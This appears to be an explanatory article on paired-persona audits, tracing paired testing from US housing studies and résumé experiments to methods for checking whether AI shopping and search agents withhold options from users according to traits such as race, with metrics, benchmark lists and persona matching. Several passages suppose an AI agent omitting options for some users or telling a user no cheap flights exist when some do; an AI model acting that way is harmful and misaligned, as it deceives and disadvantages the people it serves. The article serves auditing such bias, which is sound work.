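# Paired-persona audits: testing whether AI agents withhold options from some users

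## What a paired audit is and where it came from

A paired audit is a test for unequal treatment. Two people who differ in one trait, such as race, make the same request of the same provider, and an auditor compares what each gets. Community groups and scholars in the United States began testing the housing market this way in the 1950s. A paired-persona audit applies the method to AI agents, the systems that now look for apartments, loans, flights and jobs on people's behalf. It tests whether an agent withholds options from some users because of who they are or seem to be.

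In a 2012 paired audit of a rental office, a white tester asked to see a two-bedroom apartment. The agent showed him a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom and gave him application information for both. Two hours later, a Hispanic tester was told at the same office that nothing was available. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the case in its summary of a national study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

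Neither tester could have noticed anything wrong, because the white tester got prompt and helpful service and the Hispanic tester got an answer that rental offices give truthfully every day. Only someone who compared both testers' report forms could see the difference in treatment.

One pair is weak evidence, though. Somebody may have rented both apartments in those two hours, which is almost exactly the example Turner and James (2015) give in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* of how chance can affect a test. A second case from the same study is harder to attribute to chance because the Asian tester went first. She saw the two-bedroom unit she had asked about, and the agent offered her no others. A couple of hours later, the same agent showed a white tester the same unit and told her about four more two-bedroom units in other places (BlackAmericaWeb, *Housing Discrimination*, 2013).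 Four apartments rarely become available in an afternoon. Still, the agent may have been in a hurry during the first visit, which is one reason the researchers ran thousands of pairs.

Someone who asks an AI agent to find an apartment is in the same position as those testers. The user gets one answer, usually fluent and seemingly complete, and can't see what it left out or what another person got for the same request. The user may even be worse off than the house-hunter, who can at least walk down the street and see a sign in a window, because people often hand over a search to avoid looking at the market themselves.

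An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that searches, recommends or acts for a user. The *operator* is the company that deploys the agent and may profit from what it recommends. A *tester* is a person or program that poses as an ordinary user, and a *persona* is the identity, circumstances and aims the tester presents. In a *paired audit*, two personas that differ in one trait make the same request, and the auditor compares their results.

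### One shopper or two

Businesses and regulators have long used mystery shopping, a simpler method related to the paired audit. A trained person poses as a customer and reports back, and an assessor scores the encounter against a standard rather than comparing it with a second tester's.

In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the UK regulator that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced the following year, had shoppers ask six large retail banking firms for investment advice. Each shopper had a lump sum of £30,000 to £40,000 to invest. Nine in ten wanted to invest it for at least five years, and the rest for three or four. Beyond that, the shoppers had no script and answered the advisers' questions from their own lives and finances. They recorded every meeting, and the regulator assessed 231 of the visits against its conduct rules.

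The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) found that about three-quarters of the shoppers got good advice. In 11% of visits the advice was unsuitable, and in another 15% the adviser had not gathered enough information to be sure it was suitable. One adviser learned that a customer owed around £9,000 on credit cards and was making only the minimum payments, then recommended an investment fund and did not suggest clearing the debt. Most of the shoppers with the shorter time limit got unsuitable advice.

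One shopper was enough to show that the credit card advice was bad. But the exercise could not show whether the banks advised some kinds of customer worse than others, because every shopper had a different income, different debts and a different appetite for risk. A paired audit can show that, but it doesn't test whether the advice is good. If an agent gives both testers the same poor list, the audit finds no difference. A mystery shopper's score sheet has the opposite problem, because it can miss unequal treatment. In the second housing case, the Asian tester asked about a unit, learned that it was available and saw it, so the agent would probably have passed.

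The British exercise also showed a good reason to record encounters rather than rely on the provider's files. One shopper told her adviser that she wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on a holiday. The adviser's written report said she wanted to invest for "at least five years". An auditor who read only the bank's files would have wrongly concluded that the product matched her wishes.

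### From volunteers to a national study

Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace the method to partnerships between scholars and community groups in the 1950s. These groups sent two testers to the same housing provider to ask for the same type of unit, matched the testers' stated incomes and housing needs as closely as possible, and had each tester write down what happened straight afterwards. As fair housing laws arrived in the 1960s and 1970s, private groups refined the tests for use in court, since a pair of testers can supply the specific facts about an encounter that a court needs.

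Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, recalled that ten years earlier competent scholars had thought it impossible to measure racial discrimination directly. Local volunteers then spent seven years running audits, and HUD built on that experience in its first national study of how common discrimination was.

HUD came to paired audits while looking for a way to evaluate its fair housing programme. In 1975 it commissioned four papers on how to do this. They proposed four measures: the premium that minority families paid for housing, residential segregation, public attitudes, and how agents treated home seekers of different races. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* that prices, segregation and attitudes seemed to reflect the effects of discrimination and could not show how much unequal access there was. So HUD chose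 to observe how agents treated home seekers, as the economists Barton Smith and Peter Mieszkowski had proposed.

In May and June 1977, about 300 white and 300 black testers carried out 3,264 paired audits in 40 metropolitan areas, working from newspaper advertisements. Each tester had a 37-page manual, six hours of training and two practice audits. After visiting a rental office, the tester drove out of the agent's sight and filled in the form alone. Partners could not compare notes until all the audits in their area were over.

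Wienk and colleagues combined several items, such as whether the agent had an apartment available and how many the agent volunteered, into an index of housing availability. Rental agents favoured the white tester on this index in 48% of audits and the black tester in 21%. They used the gap of 27 percentage points as their measure of discrimination. The gap was 15 points in house sales.

They then calculated how likely a person is to encounter discrimination during a search. If 27% of rental agents discriminate and a black renter visits four of them, the probability of meeting at least one who discriminates is 1 − 0.73⁴, or 72%. For a black buyer, at a rate of 15%, it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. The calculation assumes that the four visits are independent, which may not be true in practice. This assumption fits AI agents even less well, because a person who uses one agent for every search may face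 discrimination every time or never.

HUD repeated the study in 1989, 2000 and 2012, adding Hispanic home seekers in 1989 and Asian home seekers in 2000. In 1977, testers had asked for a type of home in a general area. From 1989, they asked about a specific advertised home, so that both partners sent the same signal and the agent was certain to have something suitable to offer. Critics had also argued that agents might be screening people out by their voices on the telephone, before any tester reached the office, so the 2012 researchers began recording that stage too.

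### The 2012 study

HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 in the rental market and 3,209 in sales. For each test, the researchers picked a home at random from recent online advertisements. One tester was white and the other was black, Hispanic or Asian. They were the same gender and similar in age, and the researchers assigned both of them finances that clearly qualified them for the home.

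The testers then telephoned or emailed for an appointment. If they got one, they met the agent, asked what was available, and asked to see any homes the agent had. Each tester separately recorded every home the agent recommended or showed.

Turner and colleagues put the three stages together and arrived at these gaps:

| Testers, compared with equally qualified white testers | Homes they learned about | Homes they saw |
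|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant gap | no significant gap |

Very little of this difference in treatment came from outright refusals. Minority renters got appointments as often as white renters did, while agents refused appointments to black buyers 2.4 percentage points more often than to white buyers. Agents told nearly every renter they met about at least one available unit, although they were 1.8 percentage points more likely to tell Hispanic renters than white renters that nothing was available.

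The gap was in the number of homes testers heard about. In about half of the rental visits, one tester heard about more units than the other, and that tester was more often the white one. Black and Hispanic renters heard about one unit fewer than white renters for every five visits, and Asian renters one fewer for every six. The percentages imply that a white renter heard about fewer than two units per visit, so a fifth of a unit is more than a tenth of what that renter heard about. The gap was larger for Black and Asian buyers, who heard about one home fewer than white buyers for every two visits.

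The researchers found the gap because they counted the homes each tester was offered. Had they asked only whether each tester got an appointment and at least one home, they would have found nearly equal treatment. An audit of an AI agent could miss a similar gap if it doesn't count the options each user is given.

The lists differed much more in length than in the kinds of neighbourhood they included. Agents more often showed whiter neighbourhoods to white buyers than to black or Asian buyers, but they did the opposite often enough that the average difference was less than two percentage points. One agent was more explicit, advising a white tester against living in South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics". The agent would presumably not have said this to a Hispanic home seeker.

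One check suggests that the shorter lists were due to race or ethnicity and not something else. The researchers had some coders judge each tester's race or ethnicity from a name and a voice recording, and others judge it from those plus a photograph. Agents showed fewer units to renters whom the coders could readily identify as black, Hispanic or Asian than to minority renters whom the coders took for white. Poorly matched incomes would not obviously produce that pattern.

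Turner and colleagues think their figures probably understate discrimination. Their testers were better off than many real minority home seekers, asked only about advertised homes, and stopped before the application, the mortgage or the lease. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, reweighted the results to match the parts of each city where homes had actually become available, and the estimates barely changed. This suggests that the locations of the tested homes did not much bias the results, but reweighting cannot account for landlords who avoid advertising so that they can choose whom to deal with.

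### From refusals to shorter lists

In 1977, agents often told black testers that an advertised home was unavailable and then offered it to the white testers paired with them. Richardson (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Research*, calls this "door slamming" and reports that it was extremely common in the first study and very rare by 2012.

The record on the number of homes shown is worse. The gap for black buyers does not appear to have changed much in 35 years. The gap for black renters grew between 1977 and 1989, then shrank. Turner and colleagues suggest it grew because agents had become less likely to deny black renters the advertised unit outright, so more of these renters got far enough to receive a short list of homes. Discrimination against Hispanic buyers fell sharply between 1989 and 2000 and stayed low. But Oh and Yinger judge that the steering of black and Hispanic home seekers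 toward minority neighbourhoods has increased.

These trends are all rough, because sampling, testing rules and the way people look for homes changed from one study to the next. Most of the measured changes between 2000 and 2012 are too small, given the margins of error, to distinguish from no change. The fall in outright refusals since 1977 is too large for these problems to explain.

Someone who is refused outright knows they have something to complain about, but someone who is shown a short list has no obvious reason to complain. Turner and colleagues therefore advised HUD to pay for more testing and not to rely mainly on individual complaints. An operator that waits for users to report unfair treatment by its agent has the same problem, because users will report a refusal that looks odd to them but are unlikely to report options they never saw.

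### Beyond housing

Housing audits now number in the hundreds, according to Gaddis and DiRago's *Audit Studies of Housing in the United States*. Many of the newer ones are done by email. In these *correspondence audits*, the researcher writes the messages and assigns the names at random, so the testers' manner and appearance can't affect the comparison. They are also far cheaper than sending people to offices, but Oh and Yinger point out that the researcher usually learns only how an agent responds to a first inquiry. HUD used this approach for a 2013 study of same-sex couples looking for rentals, with 6,833 pairs of emails in 50 housing markets. An email audit is closer to an audit of an AI agent than an office visit is, because in both cases the provider has little information except text.

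Auditing had meanwhile spread to other markets. *Audits for Discrimination* lists car sales, entry-level hiring, home insurance quotes and the early stages of mortgage applications. Researchers had published audit studies of restaurant hiring by 1996, financial advisers by 2012 and Airbnb hosts by 2017. The last two varied the customer's details at random instead of using matched pairs. By 2024 researchers were sending language models the same request under different names.

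## What counts as a withheld option, and how to count it

An auditor needs a rule for which omissions to count, because even useful answers leave things out. An agent that finds forty flights might suggest only five, and most users would prefer the shorter list.

A *withheld option* meets four conditions:

- It was available when both testers asked.
- It met the request.
- The agent offered it to one persona and not to the other.
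- The trait that differs between the personas made the difference.

US housing rules have nearly the same parts. *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits limiting information about "suitably priced dwellings available for inspection, sale or rental" because of a person's race, religion or certain other traits.

A single pair is enough to check the first three conditions if the request is precise. For example, an auditor can check whether there was a nonstop flight from Chicago to Denver on Friday morning for under $250. A request for a "nice" hotel gives the auditor little to check, because almost any hotel is arguably nice. The auditor needs many pairs to show that the trait made the difference, because an agent may give the same person different answers on two tries. The auditor must also judge whether the agent had a good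 reason to tailor its answer.

The definition does not require intent. Suppose a user's name leads an agent to type slightly different words into a search box, and the cheapest apartment drops out of the results. The agent has still withheld that apartment.

Housing researchers also moved from counting homes to identifying them. *Now You See it, Now You Don't* (Ondrich, Ross and Yinger, 2001) compared the addresses that black and white testers wrote down in 1,081 sales audits from HUD's 1989 study. At least one tester in a pair had seen each of the 2,465 homes in the resulting data. A count can show that one tester saw three homes and the other saw two, but the addresses also show which home was missing, what it cost and what kind of neighbourhood it was in. Agents were more likely to depart from the original request when the customer was black, and a count would not have shown this.

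### Where an option can get lost

An option can fail to reach the user, or reach the user in bad shape, in five ways that are easy to confuse.

| What the agent did | What the tester sees | Is it withholding, if the user's trait was the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved the option | Nothing | Yes |
| Retrieved it and dropped it | Nothing | Yes |
| Refused to discuss it | A refusal | Yes, but the user knows to look elsewhere |
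| Placed it low or described it badly | The option, poorly presented | No, it is worse presentation |
| Named it and advised against it | The option, with a warning | No, it is discouragement |

An outside tester can recognise a refusal, a poor presentation or a warning because each appears in the agent's reply. When an option is missing from the reply, the tester can't tell whether the agent never found it or found it and left it out.

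The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the agent. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied the first kind of blank in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop that Market Business News describes. Eight language models chose between coffee products, but they had to request each piece of information separately, including the dollars, the cents and the weight of the package. Wadi and Ma varied the goal, which either specified the lowest price per weight or was vaguer. They also varied whether each request for information carried a simulated cost of $10. The models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price in these shares of sessions:

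| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and there was a cost, the models often never asked how much the package weighed, so they lacked one of the two numbers they needed for an easy division. Wadi and Ma could see this because Tool-Lab recorded every request for information. A customer would have seen only the recommendation. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, and models could still skip the weight.

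Clearer wording improved the result by 5 percentage points when inspection was free and by 54 points when it had a cost. Real agents don't pay $10 to read a label, but every page they open takes time and computing power, which cost money. If an operator lets its agent search longer for some customers, the others could get worse options even if the agent was never told to hide anything. Two testers could also get different options just because one worded the request more precisely.

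An agent can miss whole products as well as facts about them. In the experiments for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the shopping agent saw only the part of a web page that fit on the screen. It had to scroll to see more, and the session ended after ten actions. In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that the agents searched more widely than human shoppers do. But the agents were still less likely to inspect listings lower down the page, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. If a shop sorts its results differently for two users, their agents may therefore find different options even if the agents treat both users alike.

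An auditor needs more than the agent's answer to tell the two kinds of blank apart. The auditor can run the shop and read its logs, which show the pages the agent opened, or skip the search and give the agent a list of products. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* used the top 20 results from a single October 2026 search for "coffee beans" in the catalogue of the e-commerce company Shopify. It gave this list to three of Anthropic's Claude models, 50 times each. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times. Because all three models received the same list, the search could not explain the difference.

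An auditor could test two personas with the same saved list of options, then test them again with the agent doing its own search. If the gap between the personas appears only when the agent searches, the search is the likely cause. Asking the agent why it left an option out is less useful, because the answer is more generated text rather than a record of how it chose. Opus 5's explanation that a medium roast was the safest choice for someone with no stated preferences is sensible, but it may not describe how the model made the choice.

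Bad treatment that shows up in an agent's wording still needs recording, because it can change what a user picks. In a study of housing tests, Galster found that agents often praised mostly white areas and their schools, but rarely made such comments to black testers. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids agents to discourage a purchase because of race by exaggerating a home's drawbacks or failing to mention its good features. A separate rule forbids saying that an available home is gone. An AI agent does the equivalent when it tells a user that there are no flights under $200 when there are three. This is worse than leaving the flights out, because the user has no reason to keep looking.

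### Making the benchmark list

To know which options were available and met the request, the auditor needs a list that does not come from the agent. This *benchmark list* can come from a fixed catalogue, a live search or a panel of experts.

A fixed catalogue is the easiest to defend because it is the same for every tester. *WebMall* (2025) is a set of test shops for AI agents, with tasks such as finding the cheapest alternative to a given product. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) uses the same shops to compare four ways of connecting an agent to a website, and lists 91 tasks in eleven categories. In one task, the agent must find all offers for a particular computer processor. Whoever controls the shops can list every correct offer beforehand and then identify any the agent leaves out. But the agent may behave differently in a test shop than on the open web, where an operator may have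 partners and commissions.

On the open web, seats sell and prices change, so the auditor has to search at the same time as the testers. A careful auditor would search just before the first tester asks and again just after the second tester gets an answer, then keep only the options that appeared both times. This check would have shown whether the two apartments in the 2012 rental test were really gone. The auditor's own search can be incomplete or tailored to the auditor, so using several sites and a browser with no history is safer.

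The list also needs some variety. The Shopify test dropped "scented candle" because a single store filled all 20 places. An agent could leave ten candles off a list like that and the user would lose little.

When no catalogue lists the suitable options, as with running shoes for a beginner with bad knees, the auditor has to ask experts. Experts disagree, so an auditor who picks them after reading the agent's answers can get almost any result. To prevent this, the experts should write their list before the testers begin. It also makes sense to separate the options that every expert named from those that only one did.

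### Turning an answer into a list

Auditors have to turn an AI agent's answer into a list of options before they can count them. A housing tester filled in a form with one line per home, but an agent may write four paragraphs that recommend two hotels, mention a third in passing and compare them all to a fourth that it describes as overpriced.

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built a procedure for this called ChoiceEval. They described nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious or health-minded people, and had the language model GPT-4o write 23 questions that each kind might ask on each of ten topics, from hotel chains to wine regions, for a total of 2,070. In March 2025 they put every question to versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek that are now old, using a fresh chat each time.

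GPT-4o then read each answer five times and listed five recommendations each time, with some randomness, so the lists could differ. The five names that appeared on the most lists became the final list. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". A human reviewer also checked the lists for a random sample of fifteen questions per topic and agreed with all of them.

The voting removes mistakes that GPT-4o makes in only one reading. The human check matters because voting can't remove a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time. An auditor looking for withheld options would also have to keep more names than ChoiceEval, which keeps only five, because an option in sixth place would look withheld. The auditor would also have to record how the agent described each option, or a hotel it advised against could be counted as a recommendation.

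### Measuring what is missing

L is the benchmark list, and A and B are the sets of options that the agent offered the first and second testers. Vertical bars mean "the number of items in", ∩ means "in both", and ∪ means "in either".

The *share offered* is the fraction of the list that a tester hears about, |A ∩ L| ÷ |L| for one tester and |B ∩ L| ÷ |L| for the other. A tester who hears about five of the ten flights on a list has a share of 50%. The difference between the two shares is the closest equivalent to the gaps in the housing studies, and it shows when one tester is offered fewer of the listed options than the other.

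People who study search engines call this share *recall*. Benchmarks for shopping agents often blend it with *precision*, the share of the agent's suggestions that are right. *ShoppingComp* (2025), for instance, scores product accuracy with this blend, called F1. F1 suits a test of general quality, but it can hide an omission. If a benchmark lists ten suitable flights, an agent that suggests five of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67. An agent that suggests seven of them plus four flights that don't meet the request gets the same score, even though its user hears about two more good flights.

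*Set overlap* compares the two answers with each other. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|, which *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) applies to the search results that different accounts get. It is 1 when the two lists contain the same items, in any order, and 0 when they share none.

For order, the same study uses Kendall's tau. This takes the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau needs both lists to contain the same items, which is awkward in an audit about missing ones. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, therefore uses *rank-biased overlap*, which allows the lists to differ and gives more weight to the top. At each depth d, the auditor takes the share of the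 first d places that the two lists have in common:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × |A_d ∩ B_d| ÷ d

Here A_d and B_d are the first d items of each list, Σ sums over all depths, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weights fall. An earlier audit estimated p from how often people click on Google results. For short lists, the auditor can rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The last two measures concern particular options. *Key-option presence* is 1 if the agent offered a chosen option, such as the cheapest flight, and 0 if it didn't. The auditor has to choose the option in advance, because almost any answer will leave out some option. The *price penalty* is the lowest price the tester could find in the answer minus the lowest price on the benchmark list.

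Suppose ten equally convenient nonstop flights meet a request. Numbered from cheapest to most expensive, they cost $118, $149, $155, $162, $170, $178, $185, $199, $210 and $240. The agent gives each tester five flights, cheapest first. The table compares three possible results, with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.9, rescaled for lists of five.

| Measure | Flights 1–5 and flights 2–6 | Flights 1–5 and flights 1–4 plus 6 | Flights 2–6 for both |
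|---|---|---|---|
| Share offered | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Cheapest flight offered? | Yes and no | Yes and yes | No and no |
| Price penalty | $0 and $31 | $0 and $0 | $31 and $31 |

In the first result, the second tester never heard about the $118 flight and will pay at least $149, or 26% more. An auditor who looked only at the overlap could still reasonably call the answers similar, because each tester heard about five flights, and four of them were the same and in the same order.

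In the second result, the second tester gets a $178 flight instead of a $170 one, and loses nothing that someone looking for a cheap flight would want. The Jaccard index is 0.67 in both cases because it weights every flight equally.

Rank-biased overlap does separate them, at 0.50 against 0.97, but only because the agent sorted the flights by price. If it had sorted by departure time and the cheapest flight left last, omitting that flight would barely have changed the score. So an audit of prices should report the price penalty, and an audit of job or apartment searches needs a key option that matters to the people searching. Overlap is better for flagging that two answers differ than for measuring how much the difference matters to the user.

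### What both testers miss

The third result in the table is the hardest for a paired audit to detect, because neither tester hears about the cheapest flight and both pay $31 too much. The omission shows up only when the flights they were offered are compared with the benchmark list.

An option can be missing for all customers for ordinary reasons. By late 2025 Amazon had blocked outside AI bots from its site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why do all the new shopping bots recommend the same gift* (2025). An agent's price comparison may therefore be incomplete, as AM800 CKLW's *Canadians are turning to AI for holiday shopping but plenty aren’t sold* points out, and it will be incomplete for rich and poor customers alike. Newer brands can also be missing because an AI tool may not have enough information about them, according to NerdWallet's *What AI Can (and Can’t) Do for Your Shopping*.

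Models also favour certain options. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, found that shopping agents often concentrate on a few products and ignore others entirely, and that the favourites vary by model. In the ChoiceEval results, each model's favourite brand or place on a topic appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers on average, across all nine kinds of user. Tesla was in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars. A paired audit of two buyers would probably find that the agent told both about Tesla, but it would not detect the makers that the agent mentioned to neither.

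Rienecker and colleagues looked for those missing names by comparing the models' favourites with outside rankings. The evidence for an omission common to all users therefore depends on how well the ranking fits the request. The top ten universities in the QS World University Rankings for 2025 were five European, four American and one Asian, while the models' own top tens were mostly American. That comparison is fairly persuasive, at least for people who want a highly ranked university. The comparison for weekend trips is weaker. Nine of GPT's ten favourite cities were American, while eight of the cities on the comparison list, which ranks those most visited by international travellers, are in Asia. But few people would fly to Asia from Europe or America for a weekend, so many of those cities may not have met the request.

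Housing researchers had the same difficulty without such a list. For any available home, an estate agent could show it to both testers, to the white tester only, to the black tester only, or to neither, and no tester could report a home that neither had seen. Ondrich and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the two visits were independent once they had allowed for what the pair had in common, such as the office and the advertised home. For a group of similar homes, their model implies that:

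homes shown to neither = (shown to white tester only × shown to black tester only) ÷ shown to both

If 40 homes were shown to both testers, 20 to the white tester only and 10 to the black tester only, about 5 more were probably available but shown to neither. A fuller version of this model gave evidence that agents withheld homes in racially integrated suburban neighbourhoods from all customers. Such withholding is a form of *redlining* and is illegal under the Fair Housing Act, even though it treats black and white customers the same.

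The estimate works because a home that one customer misses may still turn up in another customer's visit. But an AI agent with a rule against mentioning a certain airline will never mention it, however many testers ask. The estimate of hidden flights would then be zero, and the auditor would find them only by searching for flights without using the agent.

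## Building two personas that differ in one thing

In a paired audit, auditors can attribute a missing option to a trait only if the two personas differ in nothing else that matters. They therefore *match* the personas by holding fixed everything that could reasonably change the answer and varying only the trait they want to test.

Suppose the agent searches for apartments. Both personas ask, in the same words, for two bedrooms in the same part of the same city, and both state the same budget, income and move-in date. The auditor must also match details a person might not think to mention, such as past chats, account age, device location and the time of the request, because the agent may use any of them. The personas might then differ only in their names. If the agent keeps telling one persona about fewer suitable apartments, the name is the likely cause.

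The agent may also fill in details that the personas leave out. If neither states an income, the agent may guess one from the name, and the two personas then differ in guessed income as well. The auditor may want to catch that guess, since real users often don't mention their income. Running the audit once with the income stated and once without it shows how much of the gap comes from guessing.

Even the form of the question has to stay the same. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), switching between ratings and rankings affected the results about as much as changing the name did. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

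### From actors to written applications

Matching is hardest with people. Around 1990, researchers sent pairs of black and white testers to apply for the same jobs in Chicago, Washington and Denver. In Denver, only the black tester got the job in 12 of 145 audits, and only the white tester in 7. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) breaks these results down by pair, and a single pair accounts for 10 of the 12. Without that pair, only the white tester got the job in 7 audits, and only the black tester in 2. Perhaps the black tester in that pair was better at interviews.

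Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe the weaknesses of audits that use live testers. Researchers matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle and trained them for days, but employers could still see differences between them. The testers also knew what the study was about and might have acted on that knowledge without meaning to. Live testers were so expensive that a study could afford only a few pairs, so one bad match could decide the result.

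Bertrand and Mullainathan used made-up résumés instead. Starting in July 2001, they sent nearly 5,000 of them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They based these on real résumés from job websites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. Most employers got two of each. The researchers randomly gave one stronger and one weaker résumé distinctively black names, and gave the other two white names. The same résumé went out sometimes under a black name and sometimes under a white one, so differences in résumé quality would not consistently favour one group.

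Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A callback is only an invitation to an interview, so the study can't show who would have got the job.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did this on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 companies. They aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one black and one white name in each pair, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid making employers suspicious. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names.

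That is a gap of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3 in the earlier study, but it is much smaller relative to the reply rate because these employers replied far more often. Companies also varied widely. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. AI agents could vary as much as employers do, so an average over many agents may be a poor guide to how any one of them behaves.

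### When equal averages mislead

Written applications did not resolve an objection that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993. Employers care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show, such as reliability. Suppose two groups are equal on average in these qualities, but one group varies more, with more very good workers and more very bad ones. An employer who holds both groups to the same standard may still treat them differently, and which group does better depends on how strong the résumés are.

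Suppose an employer adds the résumé's score to its guess about the hidden qualities and invites anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. Employers' guesses vary more for the group with the wider spread. In the table, the guesses follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the narrow group and 1.5 for the wide group, the same spreads Heckman used in his example. The table shows the share of employers who would invite the applicant.

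| Résumé score | Narrow group | Wide group | Wide group, marked down half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the bar | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 point above the bar | 84% | 75% | 63% |

The narrow group and the wide group must meet the same standard in the first two columns of figures. An applicant with a weak résumé needs excellent hidden qualities to meet it, and these are more common in the wide group. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the hidden qualities are terrible, which is also more common in the wide group. So an auditor who sent only weak résumés would wrongly find a bias against the narrow group, and one who sent only strong résumés would wrongly find a bias against the wide group.

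In the last column, employers do discriminate, by taking half a point off everyone in the wide group. An auditor who sent only weak résumés would see 16% for both groups and conclude that there was no discrimination.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, replies that the auditor should send résumés of different quality. His model of the gap between black and white applicants is:

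gap = Φ[(βX + γ − c) ÷ σ_B] − Φ[(βX − c) ÷ σ_W]

Here X is the quality of the résumé, β is how much employers value it, c is the bar, and γ is the penalty for being black, which is negative if employers discriminate. σ_B and σ_W are the spreads for black and white applicants, and Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a share of employers. If every résumé has the same X, a penalty and a difference in spread can produce the same gap, and more data won't separate them. If X varies, researchers can estimate the difference in spread, because a better résumé helps the group with the wider spread less.

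In the table, two extra points take the narrow group from 16% to 84%. On the bell curve, that is a move from 1 standard deviation below the middle to 1 above, or 2 in all. The same two points take the marked-down group from 16% to 63%, a move from 1 below to 0.33 above, or 1.33 in all. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives 1.5, the ratio of the spreads. At the bar, the marked-down group is 0.33 standard deviations below the middle, and multiplying 0.33 by 1.5 gives the half-point penalty.

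The correction assumes that guesses about hidden qualities follow a bell curve and that employers value a qualification equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. The second assumption fails if, for example, employers discount degrees only when black applicants hold them. An auditor can partly check it by varying several qualifications, because a wider spread of guesses should shrink all their effects by the same proportion.

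Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for other reasons, so Neumark could apply his method to their data. A stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black names, which is what a wider spread for black applicants would produce. The ordinary estimate of the gap was about 3 points. Neumark estimated the penalty alone at between 5 and 9 points, part of which was hidden by the difference in spread. The margins of error are wide, and he could not rule out equal spreads. Still, the objection is no reason to think that the original study exaggerated discrimination.

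### What changes when a model reads the application

When a language model takes only text as input, an auditor can send it exactly the same words under two names, thousands of times. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts Kline and colleagues' design to language models, using 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates for 6,006 real job postings.

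Unequal spread may still be a problem. Suppose an agent mentions an expensive apartment only if it estimates that the user can probably afford it. A name could change that estimate or how uncertain it is, and the gap between two personas would then depend on the budget they state. It is unclear whether models have anything like a separate spread for each group, but as a precaution the auditor can easily run the same pair at low, medium and high budgets.

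Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model for a score instead of a yes or no, because the objection applies only when the decision depends on a threshold. Neumark notes that audits of price quotes are simpler for this reason. But a score may not match what the agent would show a user, as the difference between ratings and rankings suggests.

An apartment counts as withheld whether the agent rated the user lower or was just unsure about them. The auditor can't assume that a gap between the personas at one budget will be the same at other budgets.

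### Choosing the cue

An auditor can only suggest a user's race to a model through text. This text is the *cue*, and a poorly chosen one can make matched personas differ in more than race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to pick names that were much more common among black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the ones that people did not link to the expected race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome for this reason, although the records showed that both were distinctively black names.

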